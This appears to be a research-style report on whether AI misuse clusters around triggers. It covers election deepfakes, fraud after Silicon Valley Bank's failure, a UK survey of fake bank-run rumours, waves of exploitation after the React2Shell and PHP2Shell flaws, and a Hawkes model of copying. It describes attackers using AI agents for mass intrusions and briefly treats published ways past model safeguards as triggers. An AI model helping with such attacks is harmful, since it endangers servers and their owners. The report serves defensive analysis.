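These tests don't measure actual misuse, but they show that a forger could have made a convincing picture of ballot fraud in April or in October, so better tools would not explain a late burst of fakes. False claims about fraud didn't need AI. On election day, a ballot scanner problem in Westchester County, New York, took hours to fix, and some right-wing commentators called it a sign of fraud. According to NPR, both the Republican and the Democrat running in the district told voters not to be deterred, which suggests that false claims can be corrected on the day itself, at least when the candidates agree.

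### Why foreign activity did not surge

US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence the midterms. CNA, citing the New York Times and Politico, reports that these efforts seemed minimal overall and did not show the expected increase around election day. Steinfeld's *Russland unter Verdacht* describes two fake videos, probably made with AI, in which a man posing as a former pupil of Talarico accuses him of sexual assault. The analysis company Graphika attributed them to Storm-1516, a Russian network.

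Better preparation may have prevented a surge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had staff watching for election abuse, and X said in mid-October that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts linked to suspected Russian, Iranian and Chinese campaigns. Those accounts could not post in the final week. But the US government had cut its election protection teams in 2025, and DiMolfetta (2026) found in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that federal cooperation with states and companies was weakening. Most image generators were also no stricter in the October tests. Daily counts of blocked attempts would help show whether companies stopped a surge. If they did, the counts should have risen sharply before the vote, and if nobody tried, they should have stayed flat.

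The campaigns' low reach is better documented. Cyabra, the company that analysed pro-Iranian accounts during the war, studied 274,000 posts about six midterm races between 31 August and 19 October. It judged that about one post in nine came from fake or coordinated accounts, yet real users accounted for 99.8 per cent of views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). If the proportion of such posts was similar on X alone, each one got about a sixtieth as many views as a real user's post. This helps to explain why the campaigns had little influence, but not why they posted no more in the last days. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, published more than 150,000 posts on X in a push in early October despite its low reach.

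The absurdity of much AI content has even less to do with foreign activity, because the absurd content was in domestic ads, which did increase. Strategists told KPBS that scenes like the Trojan horse did not sway voters. Many of the candidates supported by AI-made ads lost, but Republicans did badly across the country, so these defeats don't show that the ads were ineffective. A fair test would compare similar races with and without such ads.

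Some operations may also remain undiscovered. The Iranian operation that placed articles under invented journalists' names began publishing in July 2025, and OpenAI did not report it until October 2026. With a similar delay, an operation that began just before the midterms would stay hidden until 2028. However, a last-minute hoax is only worth making if it reaches many voters quickly, and journalists would probably notice one that did, so undiscovered operations are more likely to be small or slow.

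The operations may have had other priorities. Most of the Iranian articles were about relations with the United States, and they appeared more often after the war began in February, so the war was a stronger trigger than the election. Doppelgänger was targeting American, Israeli and French elections at once. A New York Times report summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* suggests that Russia may have been more interested in France's spring 2027 elections. This would be displacement, which fits the known operations better than the other explanations do, but only a few operations are known.

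### Four European elections

Denmark, Slovenia, Hungary and Bulgaria all held national elections within about a month in March and April 2026. Cesarini finds that Hungary's was by far the most exposed to disinformation, followed by Bulgaria's. The Danish and Slovenian campaigns were mostly calm until late incidents. In Denmark, a pro-Russian hacker group launched a last-minute cyberattack. In Slovenia, hackers stole and leaked material in an operation involving an Israeli agency, and the prime minister asked the European Commission's president to investigate.

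These two incidents are the clearest examples of attackers choosing the final days, but Cesarini doesn't say that either involved AI. He reports AI-made content intended to discredit opposition figures, along with covert political ads and networks of fake accounts. He also describes false claims that recurred throughout the campaigns, but gives no dated counts for any of the four countries. In EDMO's monthly survey of fact-checkers, the share of articles involving AI fell in April, when Hungary voted, but the survey covers so many countries that it could easily miss a rise in one of them.

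### A season with several deadlines

An American election also has more than one polling day. On 21 January, months before the general election, Republican Senator John Cornyn posted an AI-made video depicting a rival in the Texas primary as a show dog, without disclosing the use of AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The run-off in late May, which Cornyn lost, was another deadline for anyone who wanted to influence that race. OECD's *AI-Generated Avatars Spread Pro-Trump Disinformation Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) reports that by 10 May, realistic AI avatars were posing as Trump supporters on social media. A national count that rises slowly over the year may therefore hide smaller peaks before each state's vote.

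Laws written for a sharp peak around polling day can miss much of the activity. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election. PolitiFact found that Facebook had already shown one group's AI-made attack ads about 1.4 million times by 22 June. A nationwide version of the Texas rule would have taken effect for the general election only after advertisers had spent more than half of the $187 million.

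AI-made political content, then, mainly increases over the campaign as the vote approaches. A brief burst of covert fakes in the last hours is harder to rule out. Cyabra's study ended two weeks before election day, NewsGuard's total dates from eight days before it, and the last count of ads came from the preceding weekend. The claim that foreign activity didn't surge rests on press reports and the judgement of intelligence agencies, which have not published daily figures.

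## Do financial panics and disasters draw in AI-assisted fraudsters?

The evidence that financial panics and disasters draw in AI-assisted fraudsters is weak. It consists mainly of frauds during crises where AI use is unproven, AI fakes unconnected to any crisis, and a survey about how people might react to false rumours. Nobody has yet measured a wave of AI misuse following a financial crisis or disaster. Bank failures, unlike elections, usually come without notice, but fraudsters can still respond within a day. When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed in March 2023, people almost immediately began registering web addresses that imitated the bank's, though it's unclear whether any of them used AI.

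### Easier victims and new offenders

A crisis can immediately make people easier to deceive. Customers of a failed bank expect urgent messages about their money, and people who have lost their homes in a flood expect messages about aid. They would normally delete a message asking for their account details, but now it looks like the one they are waiting for.

Suppose a fraudster sends 100,000 messages and normally deceives one recipient in 10,000, or ten people. If a crisis makes recipients three times as likely to believe him, the same number of messages deceives 30 people, and losses triple. Higher losses after a crisis therefore don't prove that misuse has increased, but they give him and others a reason to send more messages.

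Hardship could also create new offenders, though this would take months. Someone who loses a job may turn to fraud when their savings run out, and AI could help a beginner write fluent messages or clone a voice. Say a hypothetical country has 5,000 active online fraudsters, and a recession puts a million people out of work. If one in 1,000 of those people takes up fraud over the next year, the number of fraudsters rises by 20 per cent. That is less than 2 per cent a month, which would be easy to mistake for general growth in AI use.

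Hardship may not have a large effect, because a fraudster needs a way to receive and hide stolen money, which a chatbot can't supply, and victims have less to steal in a recession. Fraudsters responded quickly to SVB's failure, which fits the idea that they expect frightened people to be easier targets, but there seems to be no direct evidence that hardship leads people to commit fraud with AI. Researchers could test this by comparing the number of first-time offenders in towns where a large employer had closed with the number in similar towns where none had.

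### Fake websites after Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023. The next day, an analyst at the security company Flashpoint reported at least 16 new web addresses containing "svb", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. One included the word "login" and another "bailout". Dark Reading's *Analysts Spot a Wave of SVB-Related Cyber Fraud Striking the Business Sector* describes dozens of new threats a day that week.

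At least some of the sites were scams. Netcraft's *Cybercriminals capitalize on Silicon Valley Bank’s demise* describes one that promised a "direct payout" of USDC, a cryptocurrency meant to be worth one dollar. USDC fell to 87 cents on 11 March because $3.3 billion of the money backing it was in SVB accounts, so its holders had good reason to want to cash out. DomainTools, a company that tracks web addresses, found a scam site first seen that day whose address combined SVB's name with that of Circle, the company that manages USDC.

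Another site described by Netcraft offered visitors a free digital collectible and emptied the cryptocurrency wallet of anyone who authorised the connection. Its main web address was unrelated to the bank, and its SVB branding was little more than a logo on a T-shirt. Someone may have relabelled an existing scam, which would make this a case of displacement.

The count of 16 addresses is too crude to measure a wave of fraud. The Flashpoint analyst warned that some might not be malicious, and DomainTools also found aggressive marketing. One person can register several addresses, and the usual daily number of new addresses containing "svb" is unknown. Still, the addresses that mentioned a bailout were very probably a response to the collapse.

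The Record also reported a warning that criminals might pose as suppliers and send companies new bank details. The trick is plausible after a bank fails because genuine suppliers who used the bank also have to send new details.

None of these tricks requires AI. ChatGPT had been available for just over three months when SVB failed, and some of the fraudsters may have used it to write their pages, but that is an assumption. Fraudsters could now add cloned voices and fake videos of bank officials. We can't tell from the SVB case whether that would lead to more attempts or only to more convincing ones.

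In a Malaysian case, by contrast, the use of AI is documented but no crisis set it off. The Rakyat Post's *[Watch] Bank Negara Governor “Caught Fighting A Guest” — Except It Never Happened* (2026) reports that scammers faked the images and voices of the central bank's governor and several senior officials to lure people into investment scams. One video showed the governor fighting a guest during a televised debate about loans and inflation. He had to appear on camera to tell the public that such videos were false.

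A recent cyberattack shows how a crisis could create an opportunity for AI-assisted fraud. On 1 December 2026, attackers exposed customers' personal data and account numbers at BRED, a French cooperative bank, which then shut down its online banking and app. Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026) reports that the bank began restoring access two days later. Customers who couldn't log in would have been expecting a message from the bank, and anyone with the stolen data could have written a convincing fake. That opportunity isn't evidence that anyone committed such fraud.

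### Disasters

The same reasoning applies to earthquakes, floods and fires, when survivors wait to hear about aid and strangers look for somewhere to donate. But there is even less evidence on AI-assisted fraud after these disasters than after bank failures. No authority seems to have published figures that separate fraud involving AI from other fraud for any disaster or market shock of 2025 or 2026.

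Figures on AI-assisted fraud after panics and disasters would be hard to collect. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote an appeal, and investigators may not need to know to pursue the fraud. Hotlines set up after a disaster also increase reporting, so reports can rise even if fraud doesn't. A useful count would record the evidence of AI in each case, such as a voice recording that an expert has examined. It would also include other charity scams, to check whether fraudsters had just switched from those.

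### The fake explosion at the Pentagon

On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of smoke rising near the Pentagon spread from Facebook to Twitter. Just after 10 a.m. in New York, the S&P 500 share index was down about 0.3 per cent. It quickly recovered once news emerged that the photo was a hoax. Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) calls this possibly the first time an AI-generated image moved the market.

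It is uncertain whether the image was AI-generated and whether it caused the dip. Michigan Public (2023) called it "apparently" AI-generated, and Snopes, a fact-checking site, wrote only that it "may have" caused the dip. Snopes cites a report that the market fell 0.26 per cent in the four minutes after one prominent account posted the claim. The timing suggests a link, but share prices often move that much on an ordinary day.

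The motive is also unknown. The earliest tweet the news agency AFP found came from an account that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, but AFP could not trace the image's original source, according to The New Arab. The person who made it may have wanted to cause alarm, play a joke or make money. Someone who had bet on a fall in share prices could have profited even though the market recovered within minutes.

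Some people worry that automated trading programs will trade on fake images. Experts cited in DW's *AI* (2023) argued that automated trading could instead be the key to market stability. Programs might, for example, quickly buy shares back when prices fall for no good reason. A single brief dip isn't enough evidence to show which view is right.

In this case, the fake image caused the alarm rather than following a crisis. Many of the people who shared it probably believed it, so they weren't misusing AI. The case is evidence that one fake can briefly disturb a market, but it doesn't show that market disturbances lead many people to make fakes.

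### Would customers believe a rumour about their bank?

A British study in early 2025 examined whether AI-made rumours could start a bank run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. The research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper used AI to create false headlines, fake websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money wasn't safe. They showed examples to UK bank customers and asked how likely the customers were to move their money.

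Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reports that 60.8 per cent of the 500 people polled said they were likely to do so, with 33.6 per cent extremely likely and 27.2 per cent somewhat likely. ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025) reports that roughly 80 per cent said they were likely to share the material.

The researchers then projected, without observing any actual withdrawals, that 1,000 adverts could lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. At an average balance of £8,267, that comes to about £3.3 million, or £10.7 million if people also shared the rumour. The study's best-known estimate is that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million. The researchers calculated this from average deposits, the price of adverts and the number of people likely to see them, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks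 of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

The projections depend heavily on how many people do what they said they would. Of 1,000 people who each see one advert, 608 should say they are likely to move their money. The projected 405 is two-thirds of that number, so the researchers may have allowed for a third not following through. If only one in a hundred followed through, the same adverts would move about £50,000.

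Far fewer people would probably act than said they would. Respondents had been asked to look at the fakes, whereas most people scroll past adverts. In a real scare, customers could also check the news, call the bank or hear its denial. A balance of £8,267 is well within the limit of Britain's deposit insurance, so the average customer would get the money back even if the bank failed. But customers can now move money by phone in seconds, which gives them less time to reconsider than they would have in a queue outside a branch.

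Neither Tech Monitor nor Cyprus Mail mentions a comparison group. Without a group that saw no rumours, it's impossible to tell how many people would have said they were likely to move their money anyway, perhaps to get a better interest rate. A group that read the same rumours written by a person would show whether AI had made them more persuasive. AI may do more to increase the number of rumours than to make them persuasive, as the researchers found that it could generate 1,000 tweets in under a minute.

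### How panic and rumour feed each other

A false rumour can start a bank run because banks lend out most of their deposits. Suppose a bank has £100 million in deposits, keeps £10 million in cash and has lent out the rest. If customers ask for £20 million back, it has to borrow or sell loans quickly, perhaps at a loss large enough to ruin it. A customer who knows the rumour is false may still want to withdraw early if she expects others to believe it. Deposit insurance weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it for people with balances above the limit.

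The resulting panic gives other people material for new rumours and scams. An analyst who sees false posts and withdrawals rise in the same week therefore can't assume that one caused the other.

SVB's customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a spike in Twitter posts before the failure, in which apparent depositors discussed the bank's problems and their own plans to withdraw money. Those problems were real, so the run did not depend on a false story or AI. Lawfare also cites a 2024 analysis by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. The analysis found that banks' share prices fell further if social media discussion of them had increased before the runs. But weak banks would attract more discussion and lose more value even if the posts had no effect.

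Russia is a more recent example of mixed causes. By June 2026, cash held outside Russian banks had grown by 17.5 per cent in a year, according to Reuters' *Central bank sees no need for extra measures* (2026). Tax rises and fear that internet blackouts would disable payment terminals both increased demand for cash. Videos on social media urged Russians to empty their accounts before cash machines ran out. In September the head of the central bank, Elvira Nabiullina, said anxiety about rumours was one cause of the demand, but denied that there was any shortage.

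360.ru, a Russian news site that supports the official account, noticed that one of the videos referred only to "recent events". People can therefore repost it after any alarming news. Someone who had prepared a stock of such videos could exploit an unscheduled event as quickly as a scheduled one. There is no evidence that anyone used AI to make these videos.

In Moldova, the alarming event clearly came first. After a cyberattack on public platforms, people spread the false claim that anyone who knew a customer's account number could take their savings. Deschide.md's *BNM îndeamnă publicul să nu se lase indus în eroare* reports that the central bank denied this and told people not to give passwords to callers claiming to represent a bank or public institution. In Serbia, Kurir's *Poštanska štedionica upozorila na nove objave na mrežama* reports that a state-owned bank asked the authorities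 to investigate posts urging customers to withdraw their money. The bank called the posts malicious, but customers can also urge withdrawals out of honest distrust or in protest. As in Russia, we would be assuming that AI was used in either case.

### What financial authorities warn about

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board warned that generative AI could help people spread disinformation that causes "acute crises", including bank runs and flash crashes (sudden falls in market prices).

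More recent warnings put greater emphasis on hacking. In August, the FSB (2026) published a letter to the G20 from its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey. He called for stronger cybersecurity in response to new AI models (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). The foreword to the European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review* (ECB, 2026) also names cyber threats, along with heavy reliance on a few outside technology providers.

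The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, now considers cyber risk the most serious of them. According to Debater.gr's *ESRB*, it also warned in December that a sharp fall in the value of American AI companies could spread to Europe. After such a crash, many investors would expect urgent messages from their banks and brokers. Banks could measure how fraudsters respond by starting now to keep a daily count of fraud attempts that involve cloned voices or fake videos.

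## Does publishing a security flaw set many attackers going at once?

Publishing a serious security flaw can set many attackers going at once, and the evidence for this is much stronger than it is for financial panics. When the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, announced a flaw on 3 December 2025, several groups began attacking within hours. By 7 January, one monitoring network had recorded 8.1 million attempted attacks from more than 8,000 internet addresses. AI's role is much less certain, because most counts don't distinguish attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and attackers could move quickly before chatbots were widely available.

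### Why one announcement exposes everyone

A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's developers privately, and they write a patch to fix it. They announce the flaw when they release the patch, so that users have a reason to install it quickly. But attackers read the announcement too, and the patch shows them which part of the software has changed.

After the announcement, defenders have much more work to do than attackers. Each owner has to patch their own servers, often after checking that the new version doesn't break anything. An attacker needs only one working method to try on every unpatched server, and can publish it for others to use. Everyone who hasn't patched is therefore exposed at the same time. The announcement is a scheduled trigger only for the few people who know the date in advance.

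Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, is the best-known earlier example. It affected Log4j, free software that Java programs use to log their activity. So many products contained Log4j that companies often didn't know whether they were using it. Within days, attackers were scanning the internet for vulnerable systems. ChatGPT came out almost a year later, so a rush to exploit a new flaw doesn't require AI.

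### React2Shell

The React flaw, nicknamed React2Shell, let an attacker take over a vulnerable server without a password. A researcher reported it to Meta, React's original developer, on 29 November, and patches were out by 1 December, according to CyberInsider (2025). Amazon saw two groups linked to China, Earth Lamia and Jackpot Panda, trying to exploit it within hours of the announcement on 3 December. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (2025) also describes attacks within hours. Cloudflare was well placed to see them because it filters traffic for many websites.

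Other observers detected attacks later. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) dates the earliest activity Microsoft detected to 5 December. The measured time from disclosure to first attack is therefore the time until any observer sees one, and it can shrink over the years just because more companies are watching.

The attackers had different aims. CyberScoop's *React2Shell fallout spreads to sensitive targets as public exploits hit all-time high* reports that Google had observed attacks by at least five Chinese espionage groups and by criminals seeking money, as well as attacks it attributed to Iran. The Chinese groups may have shared information, but they probably did not plan the attacks with ransomware gangs.

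JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's centre for coordinating responses to computer attacks, describes one server that several groups appear to have broken into. On the afternoon of 5 December, someone installed a cryptocurrency miner. Over the next two days, intruders added remote-access tools that researchers associate with at least two groups. The owner found out only when a visitor reported that the website was displaying a warning to install the patch. More than 100 IP addresses had sent the server suspicious requests. Attackers share tools, so the mix of programs doesn't prove how many groups were involved, but a single intruder would have little reason to install so many.

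Attempts to exploit React2Shell started quickly but took weeks to peak. GreyNoise runs a network of sensors that record attacks, and its *React2Shell Update* (2026) reports a maximum of over 430,000 attempts a day in late December and 300,000 to 400,000 a day afterwards. The total of 8.1 million by 7 January averages about 230,000 a day, so the daily count must have been much lower at first. GreyNoise had also noted on 8 December that the number of attacking addresses was holding steady, unlike in the early days of Log4Shell.

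GreyNoise had counted 362 addresses by 8 December and 8,163 in 101 countries by 7 January, though the later total may cover more sensors. One person can rent hundreds of servers, so the number of addresses doesn't show how many attackers there were. Over a third of the attack traffic came from Amazon's cloud. Each address made about 1,000 attempts on average, so repeated attempts from the same machines made up much of the total. A few operators could have produced most of the traffic, just as two groups were responsible for most of the denial-of-service attacks at the start of the Iran war.

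Estimates of the number of exposed systems also changed quickly. On 8 December, ThaiCERT's *“React2Shell” Vulnerability Actively Exploited* (2025) reported more than 77,000 internet addresses. Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution* cites the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems, which counted more than 165,000 addresses and 644,000 domains that same day. The count was higher because Shadowserver had improved its scanning, as Cyber Security News' *Over 644,000 Domains Exposed to Critical React Server Components Vulnerability* (2025) explains.

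Far fewer compromises were confirmed than attempted. About two weeks after the announcement, one security company knew of more than 60 affected organisations, and Microsoft had found several hundred compromised machines. Most of the successful exploits Microsoft saw came from red teams, specialists whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, so a count of successful exploits can include many harmless tests.

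### Attacks before and after publication

Sometimes a few attackers know about a flaw before the public does, so attacks before and after publication can be compared. rfxn's *cPanel SessionScribe field notes* describes 17 days of quiet probing in April 2026 for a flaw in cPanel, software for managing web servers. The vendor then disclosed the flaw, and a 72-hour surge of attacks followed. Help Net Security's *Multiple threat actors actively exploit cPanel vulnerability (CVE-2026-41940)* reports that a scan found 8,859 servers with files that ransomware had apparently renamed. Of these, 7,135 were identified as running cPanel or its companion product.

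The clearest before-and-after figures come from PHP2Shell, two flaws in the PHP programming language. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites whose server language is known. Amazon's decoy servers recorded one attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October 2026, four days before the patch. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. Even if the later figures include the earlier attempts, the hourly rate rose at least 13-fold within 45 minutes.

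Some of that traffic was defensive. *PHP2Shell*, from Fastly, another company that filters web traffic, describes about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, sent from roughly 3,200 addresses. About a third of the traffic was labelled as harmless checking. Attackers could use such labels as a disguise, and some unlabelled requests may have come from researchers, so the true defensive share is uncertain.

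Very few of the attempts seem to have worked. Sophos reported a successful break-in but withdrew the claim on 22 October, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. The main exception is a campaign reported on 26 October in which attackers took control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls.

Publishing a flaw doesn't always set off a wave of attacks. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review by the security company Hacktron, lists a flaw in the coding platform GitLab with the highest possible severity score. GitLab patched it on the same day that PHP patched its own flaw, and two weeks later there was no public report of anyone exploiting it. Flaws often become famous when many people attack them, so famous cases are a biased sample.

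The attacks that follow may partly replace others. According to Google figures quoted by the security company Aviatrix, 44.5 per cent of intrusions into cloud systems in late 2025 exploited newly disclosed flaws in third-party software, while the share using weak credentials had fallen to 27 per cent. Some attackers may have switched methods, but these shares don't measure whether the total number of intrusions rose. Operators of automated networks of hijacked machines are less likely to replace old attacks with new ones, because they can add a new flaw to a long list without dropping the others.

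### What AI changes

AI could make such waves larger by shortening the time attackers need to develop a working method. Suppose 165,000 servers are vulnerable when a flaw becomes public, and each week owners patch half of those still vulnerable. Attackers who need four weeks to develop a method will find about 10,000 vulnerable servers, while those who need a day will find about 149,000. Cutting the time from a day to an hour adds only 10 per cent to the number of vulnerable servers they find.

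On these assumptions, AI would make little difference to the number of servers at risk from an easy flaw such as React2Shell, which attackers exploited within hours anyway. AI would matter much more for a difficult flaw that takes experts weeks to exploit. PHP2Shell is closer to the difficult kind, because an attack built for one server rarely works on the next. Hacktron tested how quickly AI models could adapt an existing attack to a new target. The most advanced commercial models adapted it in hours, while the open models it tested failed. This is one company's test on one pair of flaws, but it measures the step that matters. Hacktron expects the gap between the models to narrow.

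AI also produces attacks that don't work. A security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) said that most of the published methods for exploiting PHP2Shell were unreliable on real systems, and that many were "vibe coded", meaning their creators had let an AI write the code. AI may therefore increase the number of attempts faster than the number of break-ins, but security teams still have to sort through the alerts.

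There is no good measurement of how much AI has shortened the time from disclosure to attack. A Google analyst told CyberScoop in December 2025 that this time was shrinking "from weeks to hours". For React2Shell the first attacks came on the day of disclosure, and for PHP2Shell and cPanel the first attempts or probes came before it. But some attacks were very fast before AI too, so a few recent examples can't establish AI's effect. A fair test would compare similarly difficult flaws from different years, including those that nobody attacked.

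Early evidence suggested that attackers mainly used AI to work faster and on a larger scale. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, for example to research publicly reported flaws. The Google model tested in the paper solved only 11 of 50 hacking challenges, but it is now far behind the best models, so that result is a poor guide to what attackers can do today.

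The best-documented use of AI in a wave of this kind involves the React2Shell flaw. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server that an attacker had left exposed. The attacker had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and OpenClaw, another AI agent, to support the attacks and organise the work. The operation scanned millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 break-ins, fewer than one for every 2,000 targets. This shows that AI helped one attacker handle a very large operation, but not that the operation would have been impossible, or even much smaller, without AI.

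Amazon has found other attackers using AI. On the company's security blog, CJ Moses describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoys also received requests from AI agents that criminals were running with an open-source tool for testing security. Neither case is evidence that publishing a flaw prompted the attacks. The campaign against Palo Alto firewalls did exploit PHP2Shell, but researchers found only signs of AI-assisted tools and no direct evidence that AI had written the attack itself.

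AI may also lead to more triggers by finding flaws that people have missed. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* reproduces a report on a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 13 years until a researcher found it with Claude. By April 2026 attackers were exploiting it, and more than 6,400 servers reachable online appeared vulnerable.

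### What the estimates of volume uplift rest on

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates volume uplift, the ratio of attempted attacks with AI to those without it, for nine types of attack. The largest increases are for phishing by amateurs and data breaches by somewhat more capable criminals. The model produces a decrease for espionage by the most capable states. According to the study, this is partly due to assumptions that AI tools get in experts' way and partly due to how the estimates represented uncertainty.

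These figures are judgements, not counts of attacks. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The human and simulated experts both based their estimates on the difficulty of the tasks AI could complete in standard hacking tests.

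The simulated experts were least reliable on the quantities that make up volume uplift. In the scenario that both simulated and human experts assessed, the simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70 per cent. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. The study advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

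The estimates are also annual, so they don't show whether the additional attacks would be concentrated in the few days after each major disclosure. The ratio means little for a single newly published flaw, because the baseline is close to zero, as it was for Sora 2 fakes. Comparing attacks on all flaws before and after the announcement would be more useful, and would also show whether attackers had shifted from other flaws to the new one.

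The study assumes that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards. Publishing a way to do this is the same kind of trigger as publishing a security flaw, because everyone who reads it learns the method at once. However, a company can usually block the method for all users of its own service with a single change.

### How defenders try to get ahead

Coordinated disclosure means keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready. React's developers needed only a few days, but PHP's needed about two months, from August to 21 October, and the secret leaked at the end. According to Fastly's timeline, which is based partly on the PHP Foundation's own review, the flaws' reference numbers appeared on forums on 20 October. The foundation brought the patch's release forward by a day. Within about half an hour, one of the companies that had found the flaws mistakenly published a video of a successful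 attack. Advice sent privately to a few providers of critical infrastructure may also have leaked. By the time the patch came out, more than 100 addresses were already using tools named after the flaws.

The leak shows the risk of warning more people in advance. A large hosting company that knows early can protect thousands of customers before the announcement, but each additional recipient might leak the details. Some organisations that learned of the flaws before a patch was available, including French public administrations and the University of Vienna, took their websites offline until they could install one.

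Automatic patching shortens the exposure even when owners haven't heard about the flaw. WordPress, which many people use to build websites, installs minor security updates automatically by default. It released patches for a critical flaw on 17 July 2026, and the security company Wordfence added protection to its firewall the same day. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) still told owners to check that their sites had updated. React is harder to patch automatically because developers have to rebuild and republish each website that uses it. PHP's developers no longer issue fixes for some old versions that are still in use. Two days after the PHP patch, about 34.4 million installations remained vulnerable, according to a scan cited in Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*.

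Companies that filter web traffic can block many attacks while system owners are still patching, but hurried changes are risky. Cloudflare caused a widespread outage while trying to protect its customers from the React2Shell vulnerability, according to Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025). Patching doesn't remove intruders who got in earlier, so an owner who patches late also has to search for them.

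Giving defenders early access to AI models that find flaws well could let them repair software before attackers have the same help. The researchers who found the PHP2Shell flaws, which affected versions of PHP going back to 2012, worked with an OpenAI project called Patch the Planet. If someone else had found the flaws first, attacks could have begun before anyone was preparing a patch. The attempt on 17 October may mean that somebody found them independently, but Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of them.

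The main objection is that finding many flaws quickly means publishing many patches quickly, and each patch shows attackers where to look. Hacktron counted five major security incidents that became public between 16 and 23 October. The developers of PHP, GitLab and Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, all released fixes on 21 October. A team that needs two days for each fix and handles them one at a time would leave the third flaw open until the sixth day. It would have to start again if a patch proved incomplete, as some early React patches did when researchers found three related flaws. The volunteers who maintain free software face the same pressure when they write the patches, and they also have to deal with a flood of AI-written bug reports.

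This objection is strongest for flaws that attackers would otherwise have taken years to find. If attackers are about to get equally capable models, waiting only gives them a chance to find the flaws first. It is uncertain how soon attackers will have such models. It is also uncertain how much of October's rush was due to AI, since the PHP flaws are the only ones in Hacktron's list with a documented link to an AI company's project.

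## Are the people in a wave reacting separately, copying each other or following orders?

Most waves of AI misuse probably involve all three, but the published data rarely show how common each is. Researchers have been trying to separate these causes for much longer in studies of hate crimes, mass shootings and hoaxes. They have good evidence that one event can prompt many strangers to offend at once, but they still disagree about how much offenders copy one another.

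The answer affects what defenders should do. If people are responding separately to an event such as a war, removing one person's fake won't stop the next person, who has heard the same news, so most of the useful work is preparing beforehand. If people are copying what they see, removing visible examples quickly prevents later ones. If someone is directing them, finding the organisers can stop many accounts at once. A platform that spends the first days of a wave looking for a nonexistent ringleader may leave examples up for others to copy.

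### What each cause looks like in data

A common cause usually produces a sudden rise that starts in many places at once and fades as the news gets old. Contagion starts smaller and grows as people copy one another. Ten fakes might prompt 20 more, which prompt 40, and the copying spreads between people who see one another's posts. Coordination leaves traces such as reused text, accounts that share a device or payment card, and posts at fixed times.

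Each pattern can also arise in another way. A common cause can produce a gradual rise if people hear the news at different times, or if a company releases a new feature in stages. Contagion can produce a sudden rise if an account with millions of followers shares a fake and people everywhere copy it that evening. People who copy a popular post often keep its wording, which can look like coordination. An analyst therefore needs to know who saw what and when, as well as how fast the count rose.

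### A model of copying

Statisticians often model contagion with a Hawkes process, which seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The current rate of events is a baseline plus a contribution from each earlier event, and each contribution decays over time. In the version used by Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, the formula is:

Rate at time t = μ + the sum, over all earlier events i, of n × β × e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

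Here μ is the baseline, which covers only events that no earlier event prompted. The time of an earlier event is tᵢ, and β sets how quickly its influence fades. If β is 1 per day, the influence falls by about 63 per cent each day. One event's contribution, added up over all later times, is the branching ratio n, the average number of further events that each event directly causes.

Suppose the branching ratio is 0.5 and 100 people each make one fake in response to the news. Those fakes prompt 50 more, which prompt 25, and so on, with the total approaching 200. Each fake prompted directly by the news therefore leads to an average of two fakes, including itself. For any ratio n below 1, this total is 1/(1 − n), so a ratio of 0.9 gives ten.

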